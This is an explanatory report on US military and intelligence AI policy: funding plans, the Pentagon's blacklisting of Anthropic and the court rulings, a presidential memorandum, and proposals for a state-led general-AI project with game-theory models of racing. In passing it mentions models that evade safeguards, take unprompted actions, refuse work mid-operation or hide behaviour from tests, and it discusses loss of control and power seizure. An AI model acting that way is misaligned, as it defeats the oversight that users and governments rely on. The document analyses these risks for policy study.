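The whole $46 billion is in a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass separately from the regular defence budget, through a procedure called reconciliation. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the minority party can't block it. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, told MeriTalk that the department had deliberately put priorities in the package because the rules for spending the money would be more flexible.

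This was risky, and by late November 2026 it had not worked. In June, leading Republicans on the spending committees already doubted that another reconciliation bill was possible. The administration sent Congress an emergency request that month with $67.1 billion for defence, but the closest item to AI infrastructure was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", according to Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey works for a company that sells AI planning software to the military and wanted Congress to add money for such software.

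In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion package into its regular defence bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* does not list AI infrastructure among the items moved. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence. That leaves about $19 billion of the $69 billion for everything else, which is too little for the full AI infrastructure plan.

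The Senate Appropriations Committee objected more to the method of funding than to AI. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argued that companies invest in new capacity when they can see steady budgets, which a single large payment doesn't give them. The committee also noted that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, agencies had obligated only half of its funding. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

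Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a headline carried with Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The temporary law was little help, because it mostly continued programmes at their 2026 level and the $4.2 billion line had received nothing that year. The AI Arsenal was therefore a weak source of guaranteed demand, since a chip company could read about $46 billion in the Pentagon's plans but had no order it could rely on.

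### Chips for the CIA and the NSA

The New York Times reported that the White House had approved a similar, classified request from the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies for $9 billion to buy advanced chips. According to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, the agencies run AI on networks with no connection to the public internet, and a shortage of chips was keeping them from testing or using the newest models there.

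They particularly wanted Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Many older secure sites can't provide these. Even if Congress approved the money immediately, AWS and other suppliers would need a long time to build suitable classified data centres. The agencies had contributed to the problem by not investing enough in sites for such chips, according to the same New York Times report as summarised in Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA*.

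The administration was already moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing sooner. The $9 billion still needed a vote in Congress, and outsiders may never see the result because most intelligence budgets are secret. The request may also overlap with the Pentagon's $46 billion plan, since the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the plan covers investment shared between agencies. Adding the two figures could therefore count some chips twice.

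The agencies run most of their classified AI on AWS, which in 2025 announced a $50 billion plan to expand its computing for the government. Edwards reports that AWS's August 2026 plans with Nvidia include federal "AI factories" with 100,000 graphics processors. AWS can start building with private capital while Congress debates. If it does, the spy agencies may get chips sooner, but they will rent them from AWS instead of owning them.

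## The Pentagon and spy agencies as customers of AI companies

Spy agencies that rent chips from AWS still need models to run on them, and the most capable models come from a handful of companies that developed them mostly with private money. The Pentagon has less influence over these products as a customer than DARPA had over IBM's TrueNorth chip. DARPA set a target for the number of neurons before the chip existed, while the buyer of a finished model mostly negotiates price, access and permitted uses. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, litigated a disagreement over permitted uses in two federal courts.

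### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other companies continued the work, so the protest mainly changed which companies supplied the Pentagon. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

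In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The agreements covered products and services including language models, AI agents and cloud services (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models. The Pentagon planned for the site to reach millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. The first model on the site was Google's Gemini, seven years after Google left Project Maven.

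In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. With so many suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily replace any one of them. Anthropic was not on the list, although it had worked with classified users for longer than most.

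### What classified deployment requires

Anthropic's lawsuit made public much about how a model reaches classified users. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the steps in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

An AI company first needs a security clearance. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. The cloud service that runs the model also needs approval for the type of data involved. In June 2025 Claude was cleared for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. Secret data requires Level 6 and a separate network.

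The developer then gives a copy of the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with those of people and other models. The developer responds to their feedback but doesn't run the tests. Once the model is in use, the developer cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. It can only offer a new version, which has to go through the same tests.

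This arrangement protects secrets, but it also prevents Anthropic from checking whether the Pentagon is following Anthropic's terms of use. The Pentagon, in turn, cannot be sure which requests a model will refuse, because refusals depend partly on the model's training and no test can cover every situation. Each side therefore has to trust the other to some extent.

### "All lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the public ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

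In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's main argument was that the armed forces already answer to the law and to elected leaders, and that a supplier should not have a veto as well. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering,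 told the court that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Commanders in the middle of an operation might not have time to do that. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to surveillance partly because lawmakers wrote the existing rules before AI could analyse so much information. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some location records, and a model could combine them with other data to build profiles of millions of people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't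 accept Anthropic's terms.

Parnell's statement helps Anthropic's case in one way, since a department that doesn't want to do something loses little by promising not to. But Anthropic was also worried about surveillance that is currently legal, so its restriction would have barred the Pentagon from something the law allows. The Pentagon refused to accept that kind of restriction from a company.

### Blacklisting Anthropic

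Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

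Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

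The formal determination came on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet the morning after the determination, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The orders quickly affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. The Treasury and State Department stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work involving Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or concerns.

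### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
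| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to do so. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment. The Pentagon argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years while praising Claude. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explain in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that her ruling also left the second designation standing.

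In April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

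According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was involved. They thought it was enough that Claude might refuse to work during an operation, whatever Anthropic intended. The government had pointed to an agency where Claude refused to answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's suggestion that a military operation might break the company's terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

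The two examples look weaker in the California court's fuller account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive made the comment about the operation to a software supplier. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

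The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and future versions. Any supplier, including OpenAI and Google, could train a model to behave in ways that tests miss. Anthropic differed in openly disagreeing with the Pentagon, which the appeals court considered relevant to the risk and Lin considered protected speech.

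On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by the start of December.

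For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers, and civilian agencies may also use it.

### The NSA and Mythos

The government kept using some of Anthropic's technology after the talks failed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran.

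The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the designation. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access to it because it is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited in her ruling, the NSA began deploying it that month. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a risk only weeks earlier.

Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was handling it together. In November he repeated that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities." His answer is consistent with defensive cybersecurity work, but it doesn't confirm that the NSA still uses Mythos. He also complained that Anthropic prohibited uses in battlefield management and weapons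 development, which goes well beyond the two restrictions Lin described as the final sticking points.

### What Memorandum 11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. Its best-known clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A company must also get the government's approval before significantly changing such a system. The Council on Foreign Relations has linked this clause to the Anthropic dispute, according to Fudan University.

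The clause might not exclude Anthropic's terms. Lin found that the company has no technical way to switch off Claude Gov, and its restrictions are only contractual. But officials could argue that a contractual ban also gives a company the ability to "prevent use".

The memorandum's other orders include:

- By early September, the Pentagon had to update its main policy on autonomous weapons, and officials had to produce a plan for giving national-security agencies enough computing.
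- By early October, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies had to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the best models from several companies.
- By the same date, they had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft. The help on offer includes intelligence about threats and assistance with vetting staff.
- Intelligence agencies had to give priority to collecting and analysing information about foreign AI.

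Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the new policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Such an exception could cover something like the NSA's use of Mythos, though no public document shows that the NSA received one.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advised contractors to expect the policy to become contract requirements. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and requires agencies to respect civil liberties, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses this as "lip service". EPIC is a privacy group that has long criticized government surveillance, but its complaint has some force, because a rule against unlawful surveillance doesn't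 address Amodei's worry about surveillance that is still legal.

### A Senate bill on commercial models

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would give the Pentagon more information about its AI suppliers but would not settle what the military may do with their models.

The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to tell the Pentagon who has access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protect the weights, and whether anyone has tried to steal or sabotage them. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. Every 90 days, companies would confirm that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights or similar incident,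 and seven days to report a flaw or worrying behaviour once they knew it was serious.

The four agreements of 2025 would qualify if officials valued each deal at its ceiling, but some might not if officials counted only the money already obligated. Banks presents the bill as protection against foreign spies, while Gillibrand emphasises the danger of deploying powerful AI without safeguards. In practice, the bill would give the Pentagon an early view of problems inside the leading laboratories. Congress would still have to pass it before the Pentagon could write the rules.

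### How much the contracts matter to the companies

The 2025 agreements were small relative to the companies' revenue. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, or about 2 percent of its annualised revenue, which had passed $5 billion by August 2025. For OpenAI, with revenue of around $10 billion, the share would have been about 1 percent.

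The comparison with Anthropic's spending in late 2026 is more striking. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports these figures from the company's stock-market filings.

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $200 million | Ceiling of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement |
| $3.1 billion a month | Expected payments to SpaceX for computing, once all of it is available |
| $81.3 billion | Money raised in Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 |
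| $120.5 billion | Ceiling of the SpaceX computing agreements, to 2029 |
| $900.9 billion | Total spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |

The whole Pentagon agreement would pay for about two days of computing from SpaceX, which costs $3.1 billion a month. A developer also learns relatively little from classified work, because it cannot see the prompts or use them for training. Direct payments from the Pentagon therefore can't have sped up Anthropic's research much.

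The threat to Anthropic's other business was far more serious. The company estimated that the full set of bans could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, though it was suing over the bans and had a reason to make the figure high. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" could have done even more damage by cutting off Anthropic's computing, because Amazon, Google and SpaceX all supply it and are all military contractors. Under the SpaceX agreements, Anthropic uses the whole of Colossus 1, xAI's first machine in Memphis. Lin blocked Hegseth's order in March, before Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal in May, and later ruled that he had no authority to issue it. Without her ruling, a dispute over a $200 million contract might have interfered with the training of frontier models.

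Other companies now know that disagreeing with the Pentagon can put much more than a contract at risk. Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that this would discourage AI companies from setting safety limits, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Most of those named had served in Democratic administrations, but the incentive they describe would exist under any president.

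OpenAI's experience is evidence against the strongest version of their warning. In July it said its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company can evidently keep such limits and remain a supplier. In a leaked memo from February, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's first agreement "safety theater", but he was writing about a direct competitor on the day his own company, Anthropic, lost its place. The exact wording of OpenAI's limits still matters, because a contract that bans only what is already illegal would give the Pentagon everything it had asked Anthropic for.

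The Pentagon could do without Claude because OpenAI and others offered similar models, much as other companies had replaced Google on Project Maven. Mythos had no obvious substitute in April 2026, and the NSA reportedly used it despite the ban. A company's best protection in such a dispute may be a model that its rivals can't yet match, which gives it another reason to stay ahead.

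## The proposed Manhattan Project for general AI

The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic because a private company controlled a model that the government wanted to use on its own terms. Well before that, some people had argued that the government itself should lead the development of general AI. The best-known proposal is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study relations with China. The commission modelled its proposal on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

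### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*. It defined general AI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher. A system could match most people at everything and still lose to the best mathematicians, while one that beat the best person at every task would be close to superintelligence.

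MeriTalk reported that one of the two powers the commission asked for was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with funding for them.

The other was a "DX rating" for AI projects under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, according to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. DX is the system's highest priority rating. A supplier that can't fill all its orders on time must fill the DX-rated ones first. AI chips are scarce, so the rating could let the project's companies get them before other buyers.

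Neither power requires a secret government laboratory. The commission also gave no specific funding plan, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, so nobody can compare the size of its project with that of the original Manhattan Project.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, warned that China was advancing rapidly towards general AI. But critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, thought the commission had weak evidence that China was racing to build it. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, published by The Decoder, quotes the commission as saying that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology, but the commission was referring to critical technologies in general. A country can also be close behind in AI without running a crash programme to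 build general AI, and China's official plans mostly aim to spread AI through the economy.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He expects superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the United States must not let China get it first. He gives three main reasons for putting the government in charge.

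The first is security. Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies cannot protect their models and research secrets from Chinese intelligence, so a private American lead could quickly disappear. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that supports part of this, finding that without government help, a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. But the government can help without taking over, as Trump's Memorandum 11 ordered agencies to do.

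Aschenbrenner also expects a state project to move faster, because the government can pool chips and remove obstacles to building power plants and data centres. He wants the United States to have a large enough lead that it could use some of it to work on safety. This is reasonable if a race will happen anyway, since a developer with a year's lead can stop to investigate a problem, which probably isn't possible with a lead of a week.

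His third reason is democratic control. He doesn't want the head of a company to command something more powerful than an army, and hopes Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the checks and balances of the US constitution.

### When a crash programme could work

All of this assumes that a government could buy general AI sooner by spending more. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask when that would be true. They point out that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 the path was much clearer, and separate teams could work simultaneously on parts of the problem, such as enriching uranium and producing plutonium.

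Levin and Maas call this property a problem's "surface area", and say a field is on the "runway" once the surface area is large enough for a massive project to finish within several years. They suggest six signs to watch for:

- researchers can list the remaining sub-problems;
- they know roughly how much performance improves with more compute, data and training time;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights;
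- teams can try several approaches in parallel;
- experiments give quick results;
- well-informed companies and governments start behaving as if they see a runway.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the field probably hadn't reached the runway. No leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for general AI, and none had secured even several billion dollars a year. Funding has since changed completely, as Anthropic's spending commitments show, so by the last of their signs the runway looks much closer. But well-funded people can misjudge how close it is, as Levin and Maas say DARPA did with Strategic Computing.

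The growth in private spending also weakens the case for a national project. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, a share worth roughly $80 billion in 2020. Levin and Maas assumed that only a few rich states could afford a project on this scale. Anthropic alone now expects to pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year for computing. A state project no longer has an obvious advantage in money, though it could still add security, electricity and legal force.

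### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that those assumptions make a race self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

Such an advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons they might not attack. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would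 be very close, with no lead to use for safety. China could also keep pace by stealing the results, and security that prevented this would give it more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very quickly. If improvement were gradual, other states would have time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the system. They say the assumptions behind a race make loss of control more likely and more harmful, but they don't estimate its probability.

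The threat of attack is the weakest part of their argument. Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race but doubt that a state would start a war over it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either superpower bombing the other's data centres over apparently harmless work. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race.

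### Sabotage

Sabotage is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect a state that sees a rival seeking dominance through AI to disrupt the effort with cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme case, physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks, while the threat of them could deter every side from seeking dominance.

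Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this kind of deterrence would require security good enough to keep advanced models away from terrorists, yet poor enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and interfere. Aschenbrenner's ideal project would remove that balance, because the better it kept out Chinese spies, the less China could know about how close the project was to success.

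### Who would control it

Aschenbrenner's argument about democracy depends on the government's checks and balances surviving. Katzke and Futerman doubt they would, because whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone at home. A small group could then carry out a coup without needing many soldiers to obey it. Katzke and Futerman add that a hurried, secret project would leave little time for public oversight.

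*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a merged project with several competing ones. Merging would end the race between Western companies but might make China race harder. It would leave fewer places to guard but make each a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson find these effects hard to predict. They lean against merging mainly because it would concentrate power, whereas several developers can check one another to some extent. Aschenbrenner could reply that private companies might also gain dangerous power, but that is a reason to regulate them as well as a reason to replace them.

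Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, list seven things a US national project would have to get right:

- stay ahead of other countries;
- keep its technology from terrorists;
- avoid war;
- overcome any limits in hardware or software;
- keep control of its AI;
- turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage;
- avoid a seizure of power at home.

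Even if each of the seven steps had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be only 48 percent.

They then rate the risks of a national project against three alternatives. "Light touch" means private development with little regulation.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
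| Light touch | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Threat of sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |

These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who openly prefer a halt. Even so, they don't rate a national project as worse than private development on loss of control. They think it would reduce misuse but increase the risks of war and tyranny.

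### Safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is a good idea. She proposes seven features, including a group that tracks foreign AI, work on ways to verify international agreements, and limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research. The other four concern what happens inside the project when something goes wrong.

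Technical teams would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed any ability on a list of dangerous ones. The threshold for reporting would be well below that for stopping work. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also raise objections through a representative who kept them anonymous.

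Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, a team would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. An internal audit team and a separate group of risk monitors would check this work. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model.

The board matters most, because a president who started the project to beat China might ignore a panel that could only advise. But the president would probably also have a lot of influence over who sat on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to be ready to abandon rapid development if they find they can't do it safely. That would be much harder once they had spent tens of billions of dollars and told the public that a rival was close.

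She mentions a legal way to centralise without nationalising any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Used aggressively, these powers might give the project so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the government could do this without Congress or the courts.

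### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Many advocates of a race think it is unavoidable because each side would cheat on any agreement to stop. Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that a government would not want to race if it knew its rival was holding back. An example with invented numbers shows how this depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence.

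Suppose the United States and China are equally capable and must decide at the same time whether to race for superintelligence. If both hold back, each keeps a position worth 6 points. If only one races, it gets 10 points for superintelligence, and the other, now at its mercy, gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 points on average. In any race, however, people may lose control of the AI, in which case both countries get −10.

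In the first case, leaders think control is fairly easy. They put the risk of losing control at 5 percent if one country races and 10 percent if both do, because both would be in a hurry. A country racing alone expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points. In each cell below, the American score comes first.

| Control is easy | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | −0.5, 9 |
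| **US races** | 9, −0.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |

The United States scores more by racing whether China holds back (9 instead of 6) or races (3.5 instead of −0.5). China has the same incentive, so both race and get 3.5, though each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

Now change only the beliefs about risk, to 30 percent with one racer and 40 percent with two.

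| Control is hard | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | −3, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −3 | −1, −1 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too (6 instead of 4). If China races, the United States still prefers to race (−1 instead of −3). This is a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint can last because neither side wants to break it, but a race can also last because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

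With the payoffs in the second table, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman use more optimistic payoffs: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. These lower the threshold to about 11 percent. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race, but the threshold is this low because they assume mutual restraint is much better than any other outcome.

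Both governments also have to see the danger to avoid a race. If American leaders believe the more optimistic first table and Chinese leaders the second, the United States will race whatever China does, and China, knowing this, will race too. Levin and Maas expect a prisoner's dilemma to appear quite suddenly once governments think they are on the runway, since each will reason that if it can sprint to general AI, so can the other.

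Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that states could check whether a rival was refraining from building superintelligence. Arms control often fails because inspections reveal too much about other weapons, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see. They acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less compute.

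### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, turn this argument into a model that says how bad a catastrophe must be before a selfish state would pause. It rests on several assumptions:

- There are two rational states, and each makes a single choice to race or pause.
- Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. Pausing carries no risk.
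- A catastrophe harms both states equally, and they agree on how bad it would be.
- The contest ends when one state builds superintelligence.

A "pause" here is a delay for safety, so one of the states still wins eventually. A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs *C*. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, *s* the probability that racing stays safe (0.85), and *B* the speed advantage from racing. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

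*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The speed advantage is *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With *σ* = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and a state that races against an equal but pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The formulas then give these thresholds for *C*:

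| Two equal states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps half, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty or a smaller prize makes pausing easier.

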